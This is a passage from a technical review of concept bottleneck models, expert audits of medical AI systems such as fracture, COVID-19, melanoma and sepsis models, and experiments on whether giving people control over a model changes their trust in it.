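An expert who lists concepts will usually leave something out. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated this by listing only the six foot shapes, out of ten, that appeared in the training data. In the test, 40 per cent of the robots had one of the other four shapes. For these robots, every foot concept was correctly set to "no", so the model had no way to represent whether the feet were pointed or flat. Even with every concept corrected, the standard model was right on only 77 per cent of these robots, compared with 92 per cent of the rest.

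The main argument for tolerating some leakage is that not all of it is harmful. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a position paper in which Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes harmful leakage from benign leakage, which supplies useful information that the list of concepts lacks and still lets corrections work. For example, an X-ray may show more about a knee than ten findings can express. If correcting a bone spur still changes the answer as it should, a doctor might accept a model that also uses the rest of the image.

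The extra information has to affect the answer without passing through the named concepts, and this can interfere with corrections. Suppose a model has a named concept for P waves, but its unnamed values also carry information about P waves and lower the score by 1.5 when they seem to be present. When a cardiologist corrects the named concept, the score rises by 2 instead of 3.5, because the correction doesn't remove the 1.5 reduction.

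One solution is to let a correction update related values. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this for named concepts by adding a module that learns how they vary together. It works on log odds, where 0 means a probability of one half:

new value of B = old value of B + (covariance of A and B / variance of A) × (change in A)

Suppose the model gives missing P waves a value of −1 and irregular gaps a value of 0, and the ratio in the brackets is 0.6. If the cardiologist raises the value for missing P waves to 3, the value for irregular gaps rises by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which takes the probability of irregular gaps from 0.5 to about 0.92. The cardiologist corrects both concepts by changing one, but a mistaken correction would spread in the same way.

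In tests on birds, repeated corrections improved accuracy faster with the module than with the standard model. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model. A hospital could also switch the module off and get exactly the old predictions back, which could matter if a regulator has approved them.

Marcou and colleagues extend the calculation to the unnamed values, so that correcting the P waves would also change any information about them in those values. They also add a loss for wrong answers that remain after all the named concepts have been corrected, which makes the model less likely to learn to bypass those concepts. To test this, they cut the list of bird concepts from 112 to 22 and a list of animal concepts from 85 to 9. They report that their model was more accurate than the competing models and that corrections still worked.

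On the robots, however, none of CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM beat the ordinary network when the concept list was incomplete, even with perfect corrections, although all three can pass on information beyond the named concepts. CEM's values contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a model trained on familiar feet could not use. If an expert can name the missing concept, adding it seems safer than relying on leakage to make up for it. If some leakage has to stay, the practitioner should at least check that confirming a correct value leaves the answer largely unchanged and that correcting a wrong one improves it.

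### Concepts written or found by machines

Practitioners increasingly automate concept labeling to reduce the need for human labels. A language model can write the list of concepts, and CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase, can label the images. Language models can also replace the concept network entirely. In what Skirzyński and colleagues call typed decision models, a language model answers a fixed list of questions, and a developer's rule turns the answers into an action. An expert could write or check the questions.

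Researchers can also look for concepts in an already trained network. Koh and colleagues used simple linear formulas to try to read their ten knee findings from an ordinary network. The typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. Even an accurate reading would not have shown how to change one finding without changing others.

More recent methods start from the patterns a network has already learned. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a combination of a few patterns from a large set. Some of these patterns correspond to things people recognise. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) selects a small number of them for a particular task. It starts with a conventional network as a teacher and repeatedly adds the pattern that best accounts for the remaining differences between the teacher's answers and the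 concept model's. A program then names the chosen patterns, for instance by editing images to test whether a pattern responds to colour or shape.

Stammer and colleagues report that a few dozen concepts can come close to the teacher's accuracy, while earlier methods used far more. They say a person should still check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen but not for thousands. Even a correctly named pattern can be a shortcut. A dermatologist might agree that a pattern means "ruler beside the lesion" but object to it affecting the diagnosis.

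The robot benchmark suggests that experts may find automated concepts hard to use, because even correct edits could make a model's answers worse. With concepts written by a language model, the standard approach was 72.7 per cent accurate. One perfectly accurate correction lowered this to 66.6 per cent, and correcting every concept lowered it to 64.1. With concepts listed by simulated annotators and labelled by CLIP, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent, not much better than guessing between two types of robot. Leakage caused the drops. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers only rounded the model's own concept values to 0 or 1. They saw the same problem on two real data sets.

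### Do people decide better with editable concepts?

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 members of the public. Participants in one study judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and those in the other judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items with one of four levels of help. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds, and was right on eight of the ten items.

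| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On the emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but adding concepts to the model's answer did not significantly improve their results overall. Concepts did seem useful when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who could see the concepts but not edit them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer.

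In the bird study, both groups with concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, while the group with only the answer did not. But the difference between 83 per cent with editable concepts and 79 per cent with the answer alone could easily be due to chance. The comparison with the unaided group is also less reliable because the researchers excluded 209 of the 551 participants, most of them for failing attention checks, and two thirds of those failures were in the unaided group.

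About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 on the emails and 30 of 86 on the birds). Excluding them raises accuracy on the birds to 86 per cent, which is only just significantly better than the answer alone (p = 0.049). But people who choose to edit may be more motivated to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that this can't be the full explanation, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference on the emails. Their point is fair but not decisive, because extra effort may help more when the evidence is a stripe on a bird's chest than when it is the tone of an email.

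People's edits were mostly sensible. On the birds, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concept values and 5 per cent of the right ones. On the emails, where it is often debatable whether a concept applies, they changed 22 per cent of the wrong values and 9 per cent of the right ones.

Being able to see or edit concepts did not significantly change people's overall trust in the model in either study. When the researchers excluded participants who never edited concepts, one of eight questions showed a difference. People who had edited concepts agreed less that the system would do better than a novice, with a median of 3.5 versus 4 on the emails and 4 versus 5 on the birds, on a seven-point scale. The difference is small and may be reasonable, since someone who has just corrected several of a model's concepts has grounds for thinking less of it.

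Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people are unsure of the answer but can easily check the concepts. Specialists may meet only the second condition. A radiologist, for example, can recognise a bone spur but may be confident about the diagnosis without help. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and others in which people with dermatology expertise used a concept bottleneck model on a realistic image task. The study had no comparison group that worked unaided, saw only the model's answer, or saw the concepts but could not edit them, so it could not separate the effect of editing from that of having the model's help.

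## Expert audits of trained models

All the methods so far need a practitioner willing to change how a model is built or trained. A hospital that buys a finished model usually has no such person. Its doctors can still test the model on cases they understand, work out where and why it fails, and argue for limits on its use. A structured examination of this kind is called an expert audit.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general framework by Raji and others to medicine. The framework has five steps. Auditors define what the model is for (scoping), list what could go wrong (mapping), gather documents and data (artifact collection), test the model, and decide what to do (reflection). Developers can then change the model. Hospital staff can't, but they can often decide which patients to use it on and who checks its answers.

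Liu and colleagues count a right answer as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because that process is likely to produce wrong answers later. They use the term "failure mode" for a tendency to fail under particular conditions. Doctors can't easily guess a network's failure modes from experience with colleagues. In medical imaging, 60 to 70 per cent of human errors are failures of perception, as when a reader finds one abnormality and overlooks a second. A network processes the whole image every time, so even one as accurate as a radiologist will probably make different mistakes.

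### Listing failures before testing for them

An audit starts with the intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks developers in its guidance to describe the condition and the patients a device is for, and the hospital has to check that its plans match. Suppose a developer intends a heart-rhythm model for adults without pacemakers. A cardiologist would object if a ward planned to use it on everyone, since a pacemaker adds spikes to the trace.

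The auditors then list possible failures and rank them. Liu and colleagues borrow a method from engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. In a common version, a team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the ratings. Suppose a loose electrode often causes a false alarm, which staff quickly recognise:

2 × 8 × 2 = 32

More rarely, the model misses fibrillation in a patient with a pacemaker, and nobody notices:

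9 × 2 × 8 = 144

The team should test for the second failure first, although it happens less often. A practitioner might be able to estimate how often each failure happens, but it takes a doctor to judge how severe it is and whether anyone on the ward would notice. Liu and colleagues warn that such lists can be incomplete and hard to reproduce. They recommend the exercise as a guide to thinking and say that it can't establish whether a model is acceptable.

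### A fracture model that outscored radiologists

Their worked example is an audit by Oakden-Rayner and others of a network that detects hip fractures. According to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*, the network had an AUC of 0.994 on 200 X-rays with fractures and 200 without, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It reached 0.980 on data from elsewhere. But the audit showed that the network had trouble with abnormal bones.

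*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a journal editorial reposted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, reports a second problem. The network's sensitivity, the share of fractures it finds, fell at the threshold the developers had chosen in advance. This can happen even when the AUC stays high, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases. Suppose every fracture scores above 0.6 at the original hospital and every healthy hip scores below 0.4. At another hospital, a different X-ray machine lowers all the scores by 0.2. Fractures still rank above healthy hips, so the AUC is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 now misses every fracture that scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Auditors should therefore test a model at the threshold the hospital will actually use.

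An average can also hide a failure in a small group. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 fractures, 20 of them in bones deformed by disease. If the model finds 960 of the ordinary fractures and 10 of the 20 in deformed bones, its overall sensitivity is 97 per cent, although it misses half of the fractures in deformed bones. The auditors would need more cases to say how serious this is, since 10 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 27 to 73 per cent.

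Choosing which groups to test a model on takes knowledge of the subject. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes networks for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, which are tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis. A radiologist would know to test such a network on patients who don't have a drain yet, the patients for whom it would be useful.

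Auditors can also change one thing in the input and check whether the model's output changes. Researchers suspected that a skin cancer system approved for sale in Europe was responding to the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin. They compared the system's outputs before and after applying the ink to the skin, and confirmed that the system relied partly on it.

### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on shortcuts

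Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these teams took their positive and negative images from different sources. The positive images came largely from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones often from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources would therefore predict the label.

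They rebuilt this kind of data set, made a second one from hospitals in one Spanish region for comparison, and trained networks on each. They then tested each network on images from the other data set. The AUCs come from the later version of the study in DeGrave's thesis.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC at outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative images from unrelated sources | 0.992 | 0.76 |
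| Both from one region of Spain | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the first network's advantage over guessing fell by about 47 per cent and the second's by about 60 per cent. In the Spanish data, the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods, although the researchers had expected this data to be safer.

The drop appeared in all ten network designs tested, including three that other teams had built specifically for COVID-19. Simpler models did no better. The researchers also checked whether unusually visible disease in patients pictured in scientific papers could explain the drop. They relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, and the drop remained.

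Heat maps of what the networks were using sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Other networks, trained to make positive images look negative and negative ones look positive, changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often added or removed side markers too.

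They then tested their suspicion directly by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. For the negative image, the network's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to about one half. For the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size showed that changes this large were very unlikely to be due to chance. A test on a random sample of images confirmed that the networks used the markers more generally.

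A radiologist who saw these results would probably ask the practitioner to remove the markers. The researchers tried something similar, cropping each image to its central 75 per cent and retraining, but performance at outside hospitals didn't improve. They think the networks switched to other shortcuts, such as the size of the lungs in the frame. Performance did improve when they trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals over the same period. The AUC on outside images rose from 0.70 to 0.80, even with only about a twentieth as many training images.

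Testing at another hospital can't detect every shortcut. In both data sets, COVID-19 was more common among men than women, and networks of the same design could predict a patient's sex from X-rays very accurately, even on outside images. A network could therefore use sex as a clue and still do well elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That estimate is rough, because an AUC doesn't divide neatly into parts due to disease and to shortcuts, but the marker tests don't depend on it.

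Several of the teams that built the original networks had also checked heat maps and reported no sign of shortcuts, but each had published just one to three images. DeGrave recommends examining a large sample instead, and acknowledges that doing this properly takes a lot of work and may require domain knowledge.

### Dermatologists name what changed

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used altered images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023) to look for image features that affect a classifier's output but that a heat map can't pick out, such as the tint of a whole photograph. They audited five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two were smartphone apps, two were academic models, and one was a smaller copy of the winner of a Kaggle contest.

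For each classifier, they trained a second network, a generator, to alter photographs so that the classifier's answer changed. In simplified form, the generator minimised

loss = realism error + prediction error + 3 × reconstruction error

The realism error is large if a third network can distinguish the altered photograph from a real one. The prediction error measures how far the classifier's output is from a target, such as 0.95 for "malignant". The reconstruction error measures how much of the original is lost when the generator alters a photograph and then changes it back. Including this error discourages unnecessary changes. An earlier version of the method gave it a weight of 100, which the researchers lowered to 3 so that people could see the differences.

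The new method also corrects a flaw in the earlier one, which pushed altered images to resemble real images that received the same prediction. If rulers often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions but the classifier ignored them, the old generator might still have added a ruler, and a dermatologist would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on it. The new method only requires the altered image to look real, so it doesn't encourage the generator to add features that don't affect the classifier's output.

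The generator made two versions of each lesion, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, compared the versions side by side without knowing their labels or which classifier had assigned them. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described every difference they could see. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team then grouped these descriptions into a list of terms, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs, adding new terms as needed.

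The audit covered 92 ordinary photographs and 100 images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Across five classifiers, this made 960 pairs. Reviewing 20 pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist would have needed about 24 hours to review them all, or almost six months at one hour a week.

All five classifiers relied heavily on how dark the lesion was, and nearly always treated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do. The exception was one academic model, which did the opposite on dermatoscope images, a type it had not been trained on. Several classifiers also used other signs that dermatologists recognise, including the number of colours in a lesion and irregular pigment networks.

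But the dermatologists also found many differences in the skin around the lesion. Hair, brown spots, skin texture and a pink tint all affected some classifiers, and the same feature could count towards melanoma in one and against it in another. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was consistently associated with a malignant prediction. This was clearest in the contest model, which had been trained only on light skin. The altered images couldn't show whether the cause was skin colour or lighting, though either could lead to worse results for patients with dark skin.

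The researchers checked one finding separately by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and recording how the classifiers' outputs changed. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign and another rated them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. The check also showed that how often dermatologists notice a feature is a poor guide to how much it affects a classifier. They noted a pinker background most often for the contest model, in 42 per cent of pairs, but the colour shift had its largest effect on another classifier, DeepDerm, whose output fell by as much as 0.17.

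Agreeing with the dermatologists did not guarantee accurate predictions either. Scanoma, one of the phone apps, agreed best with them about which version looked malignant, but other classifiers predicted melanoma more accurately. All five did poorly on 282 photographs that could not have been in their training data.

The method requires access to a classifier's weights. The team extracted them from the phone apps' installation files, but the developers of several other prominent models refused to share theirs. A hospital's dermatologists could likewise be unable to audit a product they had paid for if its developer withheld the weights.

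### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Auditors can measure a model's errors even when they can't look inside it. Epic, an electronic health records company, supplies a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals have used it. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises an independent test by Wong and others, in which the model had an AUC of 0.63. It flagged 33 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

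Epic's own studies at three sites had measured an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies with 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, though results varied greatly between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the alert was little better than a random one on some measures at two county emergency departments.

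That study also shows a difficulty in auditing a system already in use. The alerts were active throughout the study period, so an alert might have led a doctor to order antibiotics, which could then have affected both the model's later scores and the patient's outcome. The asthma patients in the pneumonia records posed a similar problem.

Epic has since updated the model, although the published tests don't show that outside criticism was the reason. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. The two versions were tested on different patients, so the apparent large improvement may not be entirely due to the update. The paper also reports many false alerts and large differences between institutions, and advises each hospital to test the model on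 its own patients.

The result also depends on what the auditors count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for version 2 when each hospital stay counts once. But the model recalculates its score throughout a stay, and when the researchers evaluated the individual predictions, the AUC fell to 0.62 and only about 4 per cent of alerts were correct. The second way of counting is closer to the experience of a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert.

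A doctor can use the cost rule for thresholds to judge whether such a rate is tolerable. If 4 per cent of alerts are correct, responding to them is worthwhile on average only if missing a case is at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor might accept that ratio for a disease as dangerous as sepsis. But staff who see 24 false alerts for every true one may start to ignore them all, including the true ones.

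### When an audit finds nothing wrong

One swapped marker is enough to prove that a network uses markers on that image. No number of successful tests can prove that a network has no faults. Suppose auditors try a model on 300 X-rays of patients with hip implants and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so they can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent for patients like these. They have learned nothing about patients with a new type of implant.

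Tests for particular shortcuts have the same limit. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell positive images from negative ones, the property is a shortcut in that data set. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a COVID-19 data set assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three sets curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the Spanish collection that had given DeGrave better results, but heat maps in his audit marked likely shortcuts as somewhat important to the network trained on it.

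Experts can also name only what they notice. The dermatologists could enter any difference they saw, but they would have missed a pattern too subtle for the human eye. Abstracts on a Stanford University publications page describe DREAM, a later method for identifying the signals that medical image networks use. These signals explained about 15 per cent of the networks' performance in radiology and 42 per cent in dermatology, leaving most of it unexplained.

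### Who has to act on the findings?

An auditor who finds a fault can recommend changing the model, restricting its use or withdrawing it. A hospital using the fracture network could have a radiologist read X-rays of abnormal bones without it, and the developer could add such X-rays to the training data. If a model relies on a shortcut, the developer could try to correct the model through its explanations or, probably better, collect less biased data. A hospital with no influence over the developer may have to choose between accepting the fault and switching the model off.

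Liu and colleagues want users and developers to share responsibility for auditing. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) quotes them as wanting audits to be part of a wider system of "algorithmovigilance", much as regulators monitor drugs after approving them. Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI already call for error analysis, but they don't oblige a hospital to act on it. The FDA has approved hundreds of AI systems, though DeGrave found evidence of meaningful clinical benefit for only a few.

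Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, reject an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

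These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act could give a domain expert real power, since "competence" to oversee an X-ray model would seem to require someone who can read X-rays. But these articles don't require the overseer to be a domain expert, or domain experts to audit the model before a hospital uses it. The duty to suspend a dangerous system falls on the organisation, so a doctor who finds a fault still has to persuade the management. Rejecting single outputs is a much weaker power. A nurse can dismiss every false sepsis alert, but only the hospital can raise the threshold or turn the alerts off.

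## Whether influence makes experts trust the model

Experiments disagree about whether people who help shape a model trust it more and use it more, partly because the experiments measure different things. Trust is a person's attitude, roughly the belief that a model will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting a model's diagnosis. Trustworthiness is a property of the model, and depends on how often it is right on the cases in question and for what reasons. A nurse can distrust a sepsis model and still act on its alerts because the hospital requires it, and a doctor can trust a model that isn't trustworthy.

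More trust is therefore not always better. Suppose a radiologist working alone reads 85 per cent of X-rays correctly. A model is right on 90 per cent of ordinary X-rays but only 60 per cent of those with a hip implant, and 20 of every 100 X-rays show an implant. The number read correctly out of 100 is then

always following the model: 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.6 = 84

never following it: 85

following it only on ordinary X-rays: 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.85 = 89

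A radiologist who trusted this model completely would do slightly worse than one who ignored it. But too little trust can also be dangerous. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) mentions a case in which train operators switched off automated alarms they distrusted, and accidents rose significantly.

### A little control makes people use an imperfect model

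Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they had some control over its estimates. In the first of three studies, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model, but the researchers told them its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to $5.

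One group had to choose between using the model's estimates unchanged and using their own. Two other groups could adjust the model's estimates if they chose to use them. One could change every estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and the other could change any 10 of the 20 by any amount. A fourth group saw the model's estimates and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could change its estimates, and they made better estimates as a result. In the second study, how much they were allowed to change the estimates made little difference to whether they chose the model. In the third, people who could make changes were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was superior, and more likely to choose an algorithm again.

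These studies mainly measured reliance, and they let participants influence only single outputs. Participants didn't change what the model had learned, so they were more like a doctor who overrules a model's diagnosis than one who corrects its training data. They also had good reason to use the model, since it forecast better than people did.

If people can move each estimate by at most 10 percentiles, the average error can't exceed 17.5 + 10 = 27.5 percentiles, even if every change is in the wrong direction. This limits the damage that bad corrections can do to a good model, but it also prevents people from fully correcting large errors in a bad one. If a shortcut makes one estimate wrong by 40 percentiles, the best correction allowed still leaves it wrong by 30. A developer could therefore make a poor model more popular by adding a control that barely changes its estimates.

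Some kinds of control may matter more to people than others. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) found that letting people choose the training algorithm reduced their aversion, but letting them change the input factors did not. Control over both the process and the output reduced it no more than either alone. Choosing the inputs was experts' main power under feature engineering, so the control that most improves a model may not make people much more willing to use it. However, the participants came from online crowdsourcing platforms, and a cardiologist might care more about which measurements a heart model uses.

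*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reviews earlier work and reports that choosing a model can make people more satisfied and less inclined to adjust its forecasts. People don't always pick the best model, but they are often good at avoiding the worst. This mildly supports the idea of training several networks and having an expert pick the one whose predictions rest on the best reasons.

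### People who corrected a model trusted it less

Honeycutt and colleagues expected people to trust a model more if it improved after their feedback. They showed 153 online participants three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes where a model had supposedly found human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes, and 18 of the 90 photographs contained an error.

One group corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones. The researchers told this group that the model would learn from the corrections between rounds, and had them wait 45 seconds each time while it supposedly did. The other group only said whether each result was right, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. In each group, the model's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over the three rounds for some people, fell from 90 to 70 for others, and stayed at 80 for the rest.

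People who made corrections thought the model was less accurate and trusted it less. Both differences were statistically significant but small, accounting for about 4 and 5 per cent of the variation between people's answers. Surprisingly, the drop in trust did not depend on whether the model improved. People noticed when accuracy rose or fell, but these changes made no significant difference to their trust.

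One group did more work on the errors than the other, believed that the model was learning from that work, and had to wait through the pauses. Any of these differences could have lowered trust.

### Feedback raised trust in a weak model

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in the same year, in *No Explainability without Accountability*. They asked people to imagine sorting their boss's email and to judge a model that labelled messages as being about hockey or baseball. Each person reviewed 20 emails. Some saw the three words that most influenced each prediction, and others saw no explanation. Some could give the model no feedback, others could confirm or correct its label, and others could name three words it should use.

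The first experiment, with 178 people, used a weak model that was trained on only 16 emails and was 76.5 per cent accurate. Both kinds of feedback increased trust and reduced frustration. Explanations lowered trust and made people more frustrated. Of the people who saw explanations but could give no feedback, 73 per cent said they would find the model frustrating to use, compared with 23 per cent of those who named words and saw no explanations.

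The second experiment had 180 participants and used a model that was trained on 200 emails and was 94.4 per cent accurate. Feedback no longer had a clear effect on trust overall. But among people who saw no explanations, those who had to name words trusted the model less than those who gave no feedback. They may have seen little point in the work, since the model was nearly always right and they couldn't see which words it was already using.

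With the weak model, people who named words trusted it more than those who gave no feedback did, but rated it as less accurate. They also expected it to improve more, so their trust may have reflected how good they thought it would become.

That expectation was reasonable. When the researchers later applied each person's feedback to the weak model, its average accuracy rose to 83.6 per cent with corrected labels and 86.2 per cent with suggested words. But this model's training set was so small that 20 new labels more than doubled it. A doctor who corrects 20 X-rays for a network trained on 100,000 may see no change.

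### Does it matter whether there is one right answer?

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They suggest that when there is one right answer, giving feedback feels like correcting a faulty system's mistakes. When the feedback is partly a matter of opinion, people may feel they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking.

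Their first experiment used the photographs of faces again, with 107 people and a constant accuracy of 80 per cent. It separately varied two things that the earlier study had combined: whether people redrew the boxes or only judged them, and whether they believed that the model was learning from their answers. Two of the four combinations reused data from 2020, so this was not a fully independent replication.

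Believing that the model was learning had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Redrawing the boxes made people somewhat more likely to think the model had got worse, but did not significantly affect trust. The effect of redrawing on perceived accuracy was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050 in the paper, but about 0.057 when calculated from its test statistic). The abstract nevertheless says feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy in this kind of task, which fits the 2020 results better than the new ones.

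The other two experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. A model, again 80 per cent accurate, predicted the subject of each passage and highlighted the five words that had influenced its prediction most. The researchers had made it treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history so that it would have some visible faults. One group gave the model no feedback, another corrected its predictions and rated the words, and a third could also choose better words. The participants were 144 online workers in one experiment and 94 computer science students in the other.

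Feedback made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. The model's accuracy never changed, but people in all groups, including those that gave no feedback, thought it had risen over the three rounds in one experiment and fallen in the other, which used faces.

Honeycutt and colleagues take this contrast as support for their idea, but acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity directly. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the text model explained its predictions and the face model did not. Feedback had no significant effect on trust in any of the three new experiments, so there is little contrast in trust to explain.

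The email study fits their account even less well. Each email had a right label, hockey or baseball, and participants got 91 per cent of their own labels right, yet correcting the weak model's labels increased trust. Choosing the three most useful words is more a matter of opinion, but this was the kind of feedback that lowered perceived accuracy. Subjectivity may play some part, but it can't be the whole explanation.

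### Attention to errors

After their 2020 study, Honeycutt and his co-authors suggested that people remember the errors they have to correct. In the face task, a correct result needed no action, while an error meant deleting a box or drawing a new one. The extra work therefore fell entirely on the model's mistakes. In the other experiments, much or all of the work was spread across right and wrong predictions:

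| Experiment | Extra work for people with more influence | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 2020 | Redraw boxes, on errors only | Lower |
| Faces, 2026 | Redraw boxes, on errors only | No significant difference |
| Emails, weak model | Confirm or correct every label, or name words for every email | Higher |
| Emails, strong model | The same | Lower with words and no explanations, otherwise unclear |
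| Textbook passages, 2026 | Correct predictions, and in one group choose better words | No significant difference |

This pattern fits the idea reasonably well, but none of these studies tested people's memory of the errors. The extra effort may simply have annoyed the correcting group. In a better experiment, people would do equal work on right and wrong results, for example by redrawing every box, and then report how many errors they had seen.

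Experts who correct real models can also get a false impression of their accuracy, because active learning deliberately shows them cases on which the model is unsure. Schramowski and colleagues note that the model is likely to get such cases wrong, and that choosing them may leave people less satisfied. If a model is right on 95 per cent of all heart traces but only 60 per cent of the doubtful ones, a cardiologist who sees only doubtful traces will find errors in 40 per cent of them, eight times the rate across all traces. The practitioner could avoid this by mixing in a random sample of traces and reporting the model's accuracy on that sample separately.

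### Expecting the model to learn

People tend to assume that a model learns from its mistakes even when nobody corrects it. In the weak-model email experiment, 82 per cent of the people who gave feedback and 53 per cent of those who gave none predicted that the model would now get right an email it had previously got wrong. Only 13 per cent of those who gave no feedback said that the model had nothing to learn from.

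These beliefs could explain why feedback raised trust in the email study but not in the others. The email participants rated the model before they had seen it change, so they could still hope it would improve. In the 2026 face experiment, people who believed the model was learning then watched it make as many mistakes as before. But in the 2020 study, some people saw the model improve and still didn't regain their trust, so disappointment can't be the only cause.

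Research on human teams suggests that asking for advice and then ignoring it does harm. Honeycutt and his co-authors cite studies in which people trusted a leader more when the leader considered their views, and less when the leader ignored them. They also cite evidence that people can find a system more frustrating when their feedback seems to change nothing than when they can't give any.

The methods for correcting explanations carry this risk, because the colour-image network for sugar beet kept using the background even after the biologist had rejected it. A practitioner should tell experts what happened to their advice, including when it failed.

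### Control without better decisions

A third explanation is that people like having some control. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) points out that adjusting a prediction lets people feel they are correcting errors, and may make them feel the final decision is their own. This would explain why the size of the permitted change mattered so little to Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. It seems less relevant to the face task, where people were doing a required chore and had no decision of their own to make.

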